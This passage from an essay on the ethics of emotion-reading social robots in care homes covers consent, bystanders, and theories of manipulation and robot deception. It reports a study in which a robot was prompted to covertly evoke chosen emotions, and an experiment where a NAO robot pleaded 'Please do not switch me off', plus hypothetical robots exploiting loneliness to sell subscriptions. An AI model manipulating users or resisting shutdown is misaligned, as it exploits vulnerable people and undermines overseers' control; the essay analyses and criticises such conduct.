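Suppose the NAO turns to Ruth because its software has classified her frown as sad. If it then asks, "May I use my camera to guess how you feel?", it has already guessed once. She can refuse further readings, but not the one that made the robot turn. A nurse can explain an injection before giving it, but a robot that uses facial expressions to choose whom to approach must read people's faces before it can ask their permission.

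One way round this is to enrol residents before anyone switches the sensing on. Ruth would have time to think and talk it over with her family, and the robot could still approach her unprompted. But the camera captures everyone in the lounge, so the robot also needs a way to tell who has enrolled. Face recognition would have to compare every face with a stored set, so visitors would undergo an identity check to avoid having their emotions inferred. Giving enrolled residents badges or limiting the sensing to one marked corner of the room would be less intrusive, although a visitor might sit in that corner.

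Another option is to keep the sensing off until someone has greeted the robot. A developer could let the robot detect that a person is there but not analyse their expression until they agree. The robot could then no longer pick out people who look sad. In the earlier invented example, 35 of the 130 approaches prompted by the software reached someone who was sad, while 130 greetings at random moments would reach six or seven. The robot would also still have to ask about the camera after a greeting, because someone who says good morning to it has only agreed to a chat.

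A light or a sign can show that sensing is on, but people who see it haven't thereby agreed to be sensed. Ruth won't see a light while she is bent over her crossword. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) cites research in which bystanders struggled to tell whether household devices were on, even when a light showed the camera's status. Blind people don't have even that cue. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of visually impaired people's experiences with mobile robots, one participant found it distressing that "somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them". Many care home residents have poor sight, and those who do see the light can refuse only by leaving a room in their own home.

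Enrolment is therefore the only one of the three that allows both a real choice and an approach based on a face. The light is still a useful addition because it lets an enrolled resident check that the sensing is off when she has asked for that.

### What Ruth would need to know

Most people don't know that emotion-reading AI exists, according to Georgia Tech (2025). A care home manager who describes the NAO as "a companion that responds to you" has therefore told Ruth very little. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel in which a patient agrees to a "tissue removal" but may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

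Ruth needs to hear that a camera analyses her face, even when she isn't using the robot, and how the robot responds. She should also know who can see the results, how long the home keeps them and whether her image leaves the building. In the Turin system, for example, the robot's photographs could go to Microsoft's Azure platform.

Ruth also needs to know how often the software is wrong, and she is unlikely to learn this by using it. The people who talked to the Sanbot felt that it understood their emotions, though its facial software was usually wrong. Ruth might agree because she wrongly assumes the robot can tell when she is sad, or refuse because she mistakenly fears it can see everything she feels. Telling her that the robot may mistake concentration for sadness would probably help her more than giving her more information about data protection.

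However, information alone may not make people feel that a robot respects their privacy. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four short videos and asked them to imagine being the client in each. A robot on a screen told a human coach what it had inferred from the client's activity tracker and calendar, including that a "date night" might have involved intimate activity. The videos differed in whether the robot first explained its inferences to the client, whether it asked permission to share them and whether it spoke without being prompted by the coach. Participants rated privacy and trust on seven-point scales.

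| Explained its inferences | Asked permission | Spoke unprompted | Privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.8 | 4.8 |

On average, the privacy rating was 1.6 points higher in the videos where the robot asked permission. The difference was 0.4 points for explaining and 0.2 for speaking unprompted. The four videos cover only half of the eight possible combinations, so these averages can't fully separate the effect of one feature from the joint effect of the other two. The best-rated robot took the initiative after asking permission.

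The participants knew that the client had already agreed to let the robot use the tracker, but they evidently didn't think this settled what the robot could repeat to the coach. A resident who has agreed to the NAO's camera may likewise expect the robot to ask before telling a carer that she seems low. The study used videos and data from a wearable device, so it doesn't show how people would react to a robot reading their faces in person. The robot also asked only after it had analysed the data, so the ratings concern permission to share an inference, not to make one.

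### Why knowing may not be enough

Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, make a three-part argument that social robots undermine consent even when people have the facts.

First, people respond instinctively to faces, eye contact and lifelike movement. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute feelings to abstract shapes moving on a screen. Knowing that the robot is a machine doesn't stop these reactions, much as knowing that two lines are the same length doesn't stop one from looking longer. A resident may know that the NAO is only tracking her face and still feel that it is paying attention to her.

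Second, people know roughly what a person facing them can see and remember, but a robot's appearance is a poor guide to its abilities. A robot can close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body stays on. If a resident covered NAO's eyes, both of its cameras would still have a clear view. Nothing about NAO's face suggests that it may be scoring her facial expressions.

The third part is physical presence. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to comply with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen. In one experiment they describe, participants doing a menial task knew they could stop at any time, but when they tried to, a robot urged them to continue and nearly half obeyed. Some said they did so because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected, which suggests they were making allowances for a machine even as they gave in to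 social pressure from it.

The paper then draws on law, mainly Canadian, to analyze the problem. A contract needs a "meeting of the minds", in which both sides understand the essence of what they are agreeing to. Courts generally presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with, and are less willing to help someone who was mistaken. That presumption fits social robots poorly, because standing in front of one tells you little about what it is doing. The law also limits how far a business can use a machine to change the terms of a contract, since a customer can't bargain with a ticket machine.

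Tort law covers duties that people owe each other without any agreement. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail, and the court held that the manufacturer owed its consumers reasonable care. Some relationships create stronger duties. A bar makes money from drink that also weakens its customers' judgement, so it has to take steps to keep them safe. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that a company has a similar responsibility if its robot's friendly manner leads people to lower their guard. On this view, the company can't shift the whole burden to Ruth by getting her signature. (Whether consent makes emotion sensing lawful is a separate question.)

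From this they derive two conditions. Congruence means that the robot's appearance matches its abilities, so the user's picture of the interaction matches what is really happening. Autonomy means that users decide for themselves, not because of social pressure from the robot or excessive faith in computers. They accept that no social robot can be fully congruent, because every social robot imitates social abilities it lacks. They ask designers to keep the mismatch away from anything that matters to the decision and, above all, not to influence whether someone chooses to interact.

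### A NAO and an autistic child

Berzuk and colleagues apply these ideas to a 2012 study by Shamsuddin and colleagues, in which one autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a NAO robot. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The study as they describe it involved no emotion sensing, but it shows how the conditions for consent can go unmet.

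Parents who want such a robot for their child usually have to accept the company's terms or go without, and they may not feel free to refuse if they believe the child needs it. The child may come to see the robot as a friend and tell it things he wouldn't tell an adult, without realising that it can record them. The robot is also meant to influence his behaviour. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that informed consent may be "a convenient legal fiction" in this case.

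That seems right for the boy but too strong for his parents, who could understand a clear account of what the robot records and who sees it. Their main problem is the all-or-nothing contract. If the robot also read the boy's face, the company could let them turn that feature off and keep the rest.

### Does the argument prove too much?

People also respond instinctively to a salesperson's smile, even when they know it is part of the job, and they cry at films about people who never existed. People don't conclude from this that every purchase is invalid or that cinemas need special permission to show sad films. If an instinctive reaction were enough to invalidate consent, people could hardly consent to anything involving another person.

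Berzuk and colleagues mention both cases and offer part of an answer. A salesperson can adjust a pitch to what anyone could see. A sales robot could measure small facial movements with high-speed cameras while searching the customer's social media, with no outward sign that it was doing either. The customer can also influence the salesperson, but can't influence a machine in the same way. A film's audience has chosen to watch, and an ordinary film doesn't monitor its viewers. A film that recorded its viewers and changed the ending to make them cry harder would need their permission.

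This answer relies on hidden abilities, so instinct alone isn't enough to support the argument. It also fits an imagined sales robot better than the NAO in the lounge, which probably reads Ruth less well than a good salesperson would. But people can still object to software secretly trying to read them, even if it fails.

Ruth has to decide whether the robot may read her face, and later how to respond when it speaks to her. Instinct and physical presence mostly affect the second decision. The robot puts no pressure on the first if she makes it at her kitchen table, with a leaflet and her son, but it does if the NAO itself asks her, with its head tilted towards her. The obedience experiment is a good reason not to let a robot ask again after someone has said no.

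People may prefer the arrangement that puts more pressure on them, though. Most participants in the study by Nilgar and colleagues chose speech as their first preference for telling the robot what it could use. Half of the 200 wanted it to ask both before and during the session, and nearly all the rest wanted it to ask only beforehand, in private. Only one wanted to be asked just during the session. A sensible compromise would be for a person to ask for the initial consent away from the robot, and for the robot to accept a spoken refusal at any time. This would encourage people to think before agreeing and let them refuse easily.

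### Objecting to a correct guess

A robot may need Ruth's consent to read her face, even though a carer can look at it without asking. The University of Oslo's *Is it acceptable for AI to read your emotions?* notes that people interpret each other's expressions every day, but that AI tools and the companies behind them also use what the tools read. Ruth can see the carer looking at her and say that she is fine, but she can't see that a robot has given her a score of 0.41 for sadness, or know where that score goes.

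Researchers call the interest here emotional privacy, meaning control over who knows what you feel. Andalibi and Buss, in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, interviewed 13 American social media users about software that infers emotions from posts. One compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. Another was troubled by how well such software could work, saying, "It scares me that we're so easily read." Four of the 13 were not entirely uncomfortable with the idea. The sample was small and included only people who had posted about emotional experiences.

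Larger surveys also find unease. Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, asked Americans to rate 56 scenarios from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). Respondents had to assume that they had consented, that nobody else would receive the information and that their employer or healthcare provider would keep it indefinitely. In a nationally representative sample of 300, average comfort was 49.7 for healthcare and 32.5 for work. Ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 in both settings.

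They were slightly less comfortable with analysis of their faces than of their speech or writing, by about 4 points in healthcare and 3 at work. In healthcare, they were also 3 to 4 points less comfortable with software that stepped in when a patient seemed to need support, or alerted the provider, than with software that only gave the provider insights into patients' wellbeing. The NAO in the lounge might both step in and send alerts. Trust in the provider mattered more. A 10-point rise in trust went with about 4.4 more points of comfort.

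People can validly consent to things that make them uncomfortable, such as dental surgery, so low comfort doesn't make consent invalid. It does show that many people feel uneasy even when asked to imagine they have signed. The data are from 2021 and 2022, and attitudes may have changed, but the University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports a similar result from a newer survey of nearly 600 people. Comfort was low in all 11 settings, including education and children's toys, though it was highest in healthcare. In *AnnoSense* (2025), 62.7 per cent of survey respondents were reluctant even to track their own emotions with digital tools, for reasons that included lack of time, worry about overthinking and emotional privacy.

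People can react quite differently to real inferences about themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draw conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

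Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. In interviews, they explained that an inference could be too sensitive, unnecessary or out of place. One who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they judged inaccurate and 15 that they judged accurate, so correcting the errors would not have addressed about two fifths of these cases.

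People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Average comfort was 1.7 for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for those that felt intrusive but not surprising, although the second group had only 12 inferences. This suggests that telling people in advance helps, even if it is not enough by itself. Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI company itself and 2.6 for advertisers. These were volunteers reading about themselves on their own screens, whereas a robot that announces an inference in a lounge has already shared it with everyone there.

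An inference about someone's emotions can be correct and still unwelcome. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) found that workers manage the emotions they display partly to keep their feelings private. Arthur may be doing the same when he smiles at passers-by. Today's software would probably miss his grief, but software that could detect it despite the smile would take away his only means of hiding it in a shared room. His consent therefore matters more as the software becomes more accurate.

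### A resident, a daughter's signature and a visitor

Suppose Ruth enrolled in March, after her son went through the leaflet with her. By November she is tired of the NAO robot's greetings and wants it to stop reading her face. She should be able to withdraw by telling the robot or any carer, and still chat with the robot when she likes, because she isn't quite free to withdraw if doing so means losing its company.

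Stopping future readings is simple, but what happens to old ones depends on how long the home keeps them. A system like Navel's, which smooths expressions over five seconds, could then discard them and leave nothing to delete. A record of Ruth's mood since March is much more revealing, and the home should ask about it separately. However, a robot can't learn that Ruth always frowns at crosswords without storing some information about her face. *AnnoSense* recommends letting people review and delete their emotional data, but deleting it can't make a carer forget having read "low mood all week".

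Edith, another invented resident, has dementia, and her daughter signed the form. Her daughter's decision may be legitimate, but it isn't Edith's consent. Her daughter should consider what Edith would have chosen, which may differ from what would reassure the family. Edith may understand a simple explanation on a good morning, even if she has forgotten it by lunch, so staff should keep asking her. If she turns away from the robot or seems upset by it, they should switch off the sensing, even though the form is signed.

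The robot can't be left to judge whether Edith objects, because her objection may show only in her face and posture, and the robot would have to analyse those to detect it. The benefit her daughter signed for is also uncertain. Someone who can't describe her feelings might gain most from a machine that recognised them, but the Sanbot and Navel studies excluded people with dementia, so neither shows that it would work for her.

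Daniel visits his uncle Arthur on Sundays, and nobody has asked for his consent. He is a bystander, and neither Ruth's form nor Edith's can cover him. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications on social robots in healthcare, education and homes, and recorded invasion of bystanders' privacy as a problem of consent. A sign on the door would inform Daniel, but he could avoid the camera only by not seeing his uncle. The home could turn off expression analysis during visiting hours, and residents would lose little because many have company then.

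The carers are bystanders too, and they are in view for whole shifts. Their employer controls the robot, so a carer who dislikes the camera may hesitate to say so. If the home uses badges, the software should analyse only people wearing one, and staff should not be required to wear one.

### Children, pupils and patients

Parents usually decide for young children, but researchers who work with children often also seek the child's assent, which is the child's own agreement, given at whatever level the child can understand. A six-year-old can grasp that the robot looks at your face and tries to guess whether you are happy, but can't judge what it means for a company to store those guesses for ten years, so parents decide that part.

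The child's refusal should still count. Parents may override it when a treatment is vital, but a robot playing a song in response to a frown is not vital. A child who is eager to meet the NAO will agree to almost anything to do so, so it would be fairer to ask about the camera separately and offer the robot whatever the answer. An adult should also watch for signs that the child has changed their mind, because a child may find it hard to disappoint a robot that seems like a friend.

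Pupils are less free to refuse than children at home, because they have to be in class and the person asking may also mark their work. Similarly, a patient waiting for treatment may agree because refusing seems ungrateful or risky, even if the hospital would never hold it against them. Both groups could refuse more easily if the request came from someone with no say in their grades or care, and if those who refused got the same lesson or treatment from the same robot with its sensing off.

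Asking each person for consent works for one patient in a side room but not for a camera that covers a whole class. If each family in a class of 25 has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is about 7 per cent. If any family refused, the school would have to leave the sensing off, find a reliable way to exclude that family's child, or pressure the family to agree, which would undermine their consent.

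## When does adapting to feelings become manipulation?

A resident who lets the robot read his face has not agreed to everything it might do with the result. Suppose Arthur has enrolled, and one Sunday evening the NAO estimates that he is lonely. It could respond to that estimate by mentioning the card game in the next room, calling a carer, or keeping him talking because the manufacturer charges the home by the minute. Most people would call only the last response manipulative, but scholars disagree about what makes it so, and they therefore disagree about less obvious cases.

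### Hidden influence, exploited weakness and indifference

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes the acceptable alternatives. People who learn that they were manipulated feel "played" because they did not understand their own motives at the time.

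Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but hidden appeals to guilt, desire or habit also count. Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, while others are specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". The company said it had never used this to target advertisements. A robot that could detect sadness or loneliness would find the same kind of momentary weakness in person.

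This definition combines hiding an influence with exploiting a weakness, but a person can do one without the other. In a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker wants a promotion, and his rival is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret of his purpose. She relapses and loses the promotion. Many people would say that exploiting her weakness is enough to make this manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know that someone is tempting them, they can take that into account like any other influence. This doesn't fit Gorin's case very well, since the worker never tried to hide anything and his rival relapsed even though she knew his purpose.

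In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses Gorin's case and several others to reject the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman has only attempted it, although he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk objects that this view makes manipulation depend on the victim's reaction, can put the blame on victims who fail to notice, and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. The objection is especially strong in a care home, where a robot might say the same thing to two residents and be judged to have manipulated Edith, who has dementia, but only to have attempted to manipulate Ruth, who sees through it.

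In Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A parent who distracts a toddler to get a coat on may know a good reason for the coat, but doesn't choose the distraction to show the toddler that reason. This counts as manipulation, and Klenk suspects that it is often permissible with young children. The term "manipulation" describes a kind of influence, whether or not it is wrong.

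Klenk first called such influence "careless", which suggested laziness, although manipulators may be very careful about what works. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) uses the term "indifference" instead, and its definition no longer depends on anyone's intention. A system can manipulate people if its function is to influence them and it selects its methods without regard to whether they show people reasons. Suppose a robot tries several ways of saying goodbye and keeps the one that prolongs conversations most. After a month, it tells everyone who looks sad, "I get so lonely when you go." No programmer wrote that rule, and perhaps nobody intended to manipulate anyone, but on Klenk's account the selection process is enough to make it manipulation.

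The disadvantage of the indifference account is its breadth, since a robot that plays soft music because it calms people is not showing them a reason to be calm either. Klenk acknowledges that the account risks classing too many AI systems as manipulative, and that it is still unclear exactly what "revealing reasons" requires. The account is therefore useful for finding behaviour that needs a justification, but a company or a court would need something more to decide which behaviour to stop.

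### Slowing down, joking and keeping someone talking

The accounts agree about some adaptations and disagree about others.

| What the robot does | Hidden influence? | Exploits a weakness? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down for a confused user | No | No | No |
| Jokes to cheer up a sad user | Partly, but usually no decision is at stake | Usually not | Depends on how it chose the joke |
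| Prolongs a chat or sells something when the user looks lonely | Yes, if the user can't tell why | Yes | Yes, if it does whatever works |

Suppose Ruth looks confused while the NAO explains how to set an alarm on her new phone, so it repeats the steps more slowly. She can easily notice the change, and it helps her understand what she is doing. The robot is compensating for her difficulty rather than exploiting it. Now suppose it is explaining a paid subscription and "simplifies" by leaving out the renewal charge. It is using her confusion to get her signature, and all three tests give the opposite answer. The robot detects confusion in both cases, so the emotion alone cannot show whether it is manipulating her.

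Jokes are harder to classify. Arthur knows that he is hearing a joke, but he may not know that the robot told it because of his facial expression. He has no decision to make, so the hidden-influence definition does not cover his change of mood unless the robot is cheering him up before asking for something. Klenk's definition covers feelings as well as decisions. A good joke gives Arthur a reason to laugh, but a program that runs through jokes, songs and compliments until his valence score rises takes no account of whether he has anything to be cheerful about. Under Klenk's definition, the program manipulates him, though perhaps harmlessly.

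One joke can't do much damage, but Ifländer and colleagues worry that months of such treatment could gradually detach people's emotional responses from what they value, which they call "affective self-alienation". A widower whose robot turned cheerful at every sign of grief might eventually mourn less without noticing the change. The argument is theoretical, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary recovery. Still, it gives designers a reason not to have robots joke every time someone is sad.

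The accounts agree most about loneliness. Arthur's nephew Daniel has just left, and the robot says, "Don't go yet," and then offers a monthly plan with more stories. Suppose it made the offer because he looked lonely. Arthur has no easy way to find that out, the offer comes when company is hardest to refuse, and the software makes it then because that sells plans. If the robot instead said, "You look lonely, and lonely people often buy this plan," Arthur could take the tactic into account, so Susser and colleagues would have difficulty calling it manipulation. The offer would still exploit his loneliness, and the company could still be indifferent to reasons if it used this wording only because it sold more plans. Klenk makes the same point about a politician who gives voters sound arguments merely because they win votes.

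Prolonging a conversation isn't always manipulative, because Arthur may have a good reason to carry on. If the robot says, "There's time for another story, if you'd like one," it tells him about an option he might enjoy and leaves him free to go to bed.

People also disagree about what harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues argue that it threatens autonomy, because its victims' choices are no longer their own, though they accept that a greater benefit can sometimes justify it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. One unwise subscription would not show that Arthur had lost control of his life, but selling it to him that way could still be wrong, because he would have paid for something he didn't want while he was grieving.

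### Three kinds of robot deception

A robot can also mislead people about itself. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception:

- External state deception misrepresents the world outside the robot. For example, it tells Arthur that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when it says, "I missed you."
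- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or inner state that it does have. For example, it makes small talk without any sign that it is scoring the listener's face.

The most familiar complaint about social robots is that they fake emotions, which is called superficial state deception. Danaher approaches it through "ethical behaviourism", the view that we should judge whether a robot has a given state by its behaviour. This makes faking harder to prove, and a critic can reply that it makes faking almost impossible by definition. A simpler check for the NAO is its battery level, which partly determines its "mood", so a sad remark might mean only that the robot needs charging.

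Hidden state deception is more worrying for emotion sensing. A resident may know that the robot's feelings are an act but not that it is recording hers. Explaining the sensing clearly before she enrols removes most of this deception, but does not address the robot's false expressions of feeling, such as "I missed you".

Some writers argue that a person who believes a robot cares about her is deceived, even if nobody meant her to believe it. Researchers call this emotional deception. It can lead to emotional attachment, in which a person becomes fond of the robot and may rely on it. *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots* (Van Maris, 2021) tested whether a robot's displays of emotion have these effects, using surveys, laboratory experiments and longer field studies, including one with older adults. Both deception and attachment may have occurred, but their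 impact on users was low.

That counts against the assumption that any display of emotion by a robot harms older people. Van Maris does describe how harm could happen. A person who thinks an expressive robot is aware of its surroundings might expect it to move aside, and fall over it. Someone else might be upset when a robot that had seemed to understand responded badly. The research was about robots that express emotion, so we can't conclude from it what would happen if a robot also adapted its expressions to each person's mood and was used to sell things.

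### The Sanbot's concealed goal

The Sanbot study by Dragut and colleagues shows how easily a developer can build a hidden emotional goal into a robot. The prompt had blanks for the topic, the role and the emotion to evoke. It instructed the language model to evoke that emotion without naming it, through word choice, tone and context, and to steer the conversation towards whatever was likely to trigger it. The model was to continue until it judged that the user had felt the emotion, or for five exchanges at most.

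In the first round, the robot tried to provoke disgust, anger, sadness or fear in 11 of the 20 conversations. It brought up unpleasant habits of animals to provoke disgust, and dwelt on the danger in a participant's story to provoke fear. In the second round, it tried to make participants happy in every conversation. One published example begins with the robot describing an old photograph of itself and its sister dressed as superheroes, and saying it "couldn't stop laughing". In Danaher's terms, the invented photograph is external state deception and the claim to have laughed is superficial state deception, although few adults would believe either.

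After the second round, 12 of the 20 participants said they had felt happy. Nobody had chosen happiness before the first conversation, and only two had chosen it after the first round. This is consistent with the robot being able to make people happy on purpose, but there was no control condition, such as a version that simply chatted, so we can't tell how much the instruction contributed. Participants were more used to the robot by the second round, and the topics had changed from mainly nature and animals to "random" ones. People may also enjoy talking about a trip to a theme park whether or not the robot has a goal, or say they enjoyed it to be polite.

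The first round gives little support to the idea that the robot could produce any emotion on demand. The robot tried to evoke disgust in five conversations, including by talking about carrion, but only one of all 40 conversations ended with a participant reporting disgust, though others may have felt it briefly.

Dragut and colleagues asked participants after each conversation which emotion the robot had been trying to evoke. When the hidden goal was happiness, participants mistook it for fear four times, disgust four times and surprise twice. On average, they rated the statement that the robot's attitude had affected their feelings 3.1 out of 5 after the first conversation and 3.5 after the second. So people could tell, to some extent, that the robot was affecting them without knowing which emotion it was trying to evoke.

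This does not mean that the researchers wronged their participants. All of them had heard the study's objectives and consented, and the question after the first conversation showed them that the robot had an emotional aim. They did not have to buy anything or make a decision, so the study does not meet Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires a decision to be exploited. Klenk's definition fits better, because the prompt asked for whatever language would evoke the feeling. Even then, the result was sometimes innocent. The participant who talked about the theme park remembered roller coasters she had loved, which is a good reason to feel happy.

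The same prompt would be more troubling in a care home, where a company could fill in the blanks with "friend", "family" and "guilt" shortly before the robot mentioned a subscription. Residents would not have agreed to take part in an experiment, and no researcher would ask them afterwards what they thought the robot was trying to do.

### Do emotional robots change what people do?

A concealed goal matters less if robots are bad at influencing people. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, using a NAO robot that interviewed 42 university students about studying, sleep and coffee for 15 to 20 minutes. One version followed a neutral script with its eye lights off. The other inferred emotion from the words of the student's last answer, not from the face, and chose the matching variant from eight versions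 of its next line. It also changed the colour of its eyes. Both versions cited research and recommended seven to nine hours of sleep and moderate amounts of coffee.

The researchers dropped eight of the 27 conversations with the emotional robot, five because of technical faults and three because the robot had matched the student's emotions too poorly. That left 19 to compare with 15 neutral ones. Students rated their agreement with six statements about sleep and coffee before and after the conversation, and the emotional version had little effect. Buracchio and colleagues report one change as significant, a rise from 2.9 to 3.6 out of 7 in agreement that moderate caffeine can help performance, but they give a p-value of 0.158, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

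Other signs of persuasion were mixed. About 30 per cent of the students who had met the emotional robot said they might change how they studied, compared with none in the neutral group. But when the researchers offered drinks afterwards, 47 per cent of the neutral group said they were avoiding coffee because of the conversation, compared with 20 per cent of those who had met the emotional robot. With groups this small and so many measures, a few differences would appear by chance.

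The emotional robot had a clearer effect on what students thought of it. They scored it 29.1 for emotional responsiveness, against 22.3 for the neutral one, and 19.4 against 15.5 for understanding and trust. They also attributed more emotions and more knowledge to it. Buracchio and colleagues report a difference in attributed intentions too, but the averages and spreads they give are compatible with chance. The emotional robot said things such as "I've felt frustrated", so the students may have been responding to its claims about itself as much as to how it matched their mood. Because the analysis left out the badly matched conversations, it provides little evidence about a robot that often misreads people.

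A more dramatic experiment with a NAO robot did change behaviour. Houser's *How machines could manipulate your emotions* describes a German study in which 85 volunteers played a question game and built a schedule with the robot, which was either chatty or businesslike. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. These people took about three times as long to decide, and 13 of them, roughly three in ten, left it on.

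The robot pleaded openly to be left on, so it is hard to call the plea hidden influence. It was superficial state deception, because the robot expressed a fear it didn't have. On Klenk's account it was probably also manipulation, since an invented fear is no reason to leave a machine on. But the robot was asking for very little, and the researchers had said that switching it off was optional. People who would leave a robot on when it pleads might still refuse to give it money.

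People were more likely to leave the robot on if it had been businesslike beforehand. The researchers suggest that the outburst was more of a shock from a robot that had shown no emotion. If so, months of friendly chat might make residents less susceptible to a sudden plea. That would conflict with the usual fear that a robot first wins people's affection and then uses it.

Users' own emotions may also affect how they see a robot and whether they follow its instructions. In *Happiness improves perceptions and game performance in an escape room* (2025), 46 students tried to escape from a room with help from a robot agent. Happy participants found it more likable, safer and more comfortable to be with than angry ones did. But the angry participants complied more with its instructions, and fewer of them escaped. Among those who failed, the angry ones also had more "cognitive trust" in the robot,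 roughly confidence in its competence.

In these experiments, liking a robot, trusting it and doing what it says did not always increase together. The emotional NAO gained trust without clearly changing opinions. The pleading NAO changed behaviour most when it had been least friendly, and angry people obeyed a robot that they liked less. The tasks may explain part of this, since a student forms a view of coffee over years but has to decide quickly how to respond to a stranger's plea or a locked room. Robots that make urgent requests of people under strain may deserve the most concern, but that is a guess from three very different studies.

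The anger result could also be misused, since a robot that could detect anger might wait for it before asking a resident to join an activity or accept a charge. None of these experiments tested this. The pleading NAO did not adapt to anyone's mood, and the escape-room study compared users' emotions, not different ways of responding to them. To test the worry, researchers would have to let one robot time its requests by the person's mood and another at random, then compare how often people agreed to something they later regretted. An ethics committee might allow this for a small purchase that the researchers refunded.

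### A toy dinosaur that reads emotions

Children may be easier to influence, and in the virtual NAO study described earlier they thought even an apathetic robot had feelings. A robot could nudge them by changing how it presents a choice without removing any options, for example by greeting a child's toothbrush with a happy dance. *On manipulation by emotional AI* summarises earlier interviews with experts on emotion-sensing toys in Britain and the United States. The experts saw good uses for nudging children, but also feared "outright manipulation" of children and of tired or stressed parents. The interviews gathered informed opinions and did not measure what such toys do.

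The same paper reports the views of 46 members of the British public, gathered in ten online focus groups in 2021. These included groups of younger, older and disabled people and members of ethnic minorities. Participants followed a story in which they considered buying a "Dino-emotion toy" for a friend's child. According to the packaging, the toy detected speech and facial expressions and responded with 99 roars, grunts, coos and head postures. It would also monitor the child's wellbeing, offer parenting advice and recommend the company's other products. Participants read one enthusiastic review and one worried one.

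Many people saw the toy's appeal. One thought children would love its reactions, and another thought it could be a decent substitute when parents were busy. But people in every kind of group raised concerns about manipulation. Ron, from one of the older groups, suspected the toy would notice a child struggling to read so that the company could sell a product to fix the problem. Linda thought its reports could make people feel like bad parents. Bina feared it might correct a child according to the AI's values instead of the family's.

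Ron and Linda were as worried about the parents' weaknesses as the child's. A toy could read a child's emotions accurately and use them to exploit a parent who wasn't in the room. The same could happen in a care home. A message telling Edith's daughter that her mother "seemed lonely 14 times this week", followed by an offer of extra companionship sessions, would put pressure on the daughter. Edith would never know, and her daughter could not check whether the 14 readings were right.

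In the summer of 2022, researchers surveyed 2,068 UK adults about a toy that inferred emotion from tone of voice and might try to cheer up a sad child. Opinion was divided on whether it sounded like fun, with 38 per cent comfortable with it, 34 per cent uncomfortable and 28 per cent who didn't know. Respondents agreed more about the risks. 68 per cent were concerned about where the data would go and who might use it, such as advertisers selling more toys, and 63 per cent were concerned about what the toy would say to the child or advise.

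The wording may have raised the last two figures, because people tend to agree with statements, and these began "I would have concerns". Both statements also combined several worries, so someone who cared only about data security would count the same as someone who feared manipulation. Most respondents had probably never seen such a toy, and the survey predates the boom in AI chatbots. The survey is good evidence that people who are open to a responsive toy still don't trust the business behind it, but it isn't evidence of whether the toy would manipulate anyone.

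### Isn't this just tact?

Good carers often adapt to people's feelings. A nurse lowers her voice for a frightened patient, waits for a better day to mention moving rooms, and suggests a cup of tea when he goes quiet. She doesn't tell him that she has noticed his mood, and it would often be unkind if she did. If adapting to feelings without saying so is manipulative, then tact is manipulative too, and the most honest robot would ignore people's feelings even when they were bereaved.

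This defence is a good answer to anyone who objects to all unannounced adaptation, and it is consistent with the accounts above. Arthur could easily guess why the nurse offered tea if he thought about it, so her influence is not hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, and Klenk allows that some manipulation is permissible. But the defence depends on a company's robot being in the same position as the nurse, and there are three reasons to doubt that it is.

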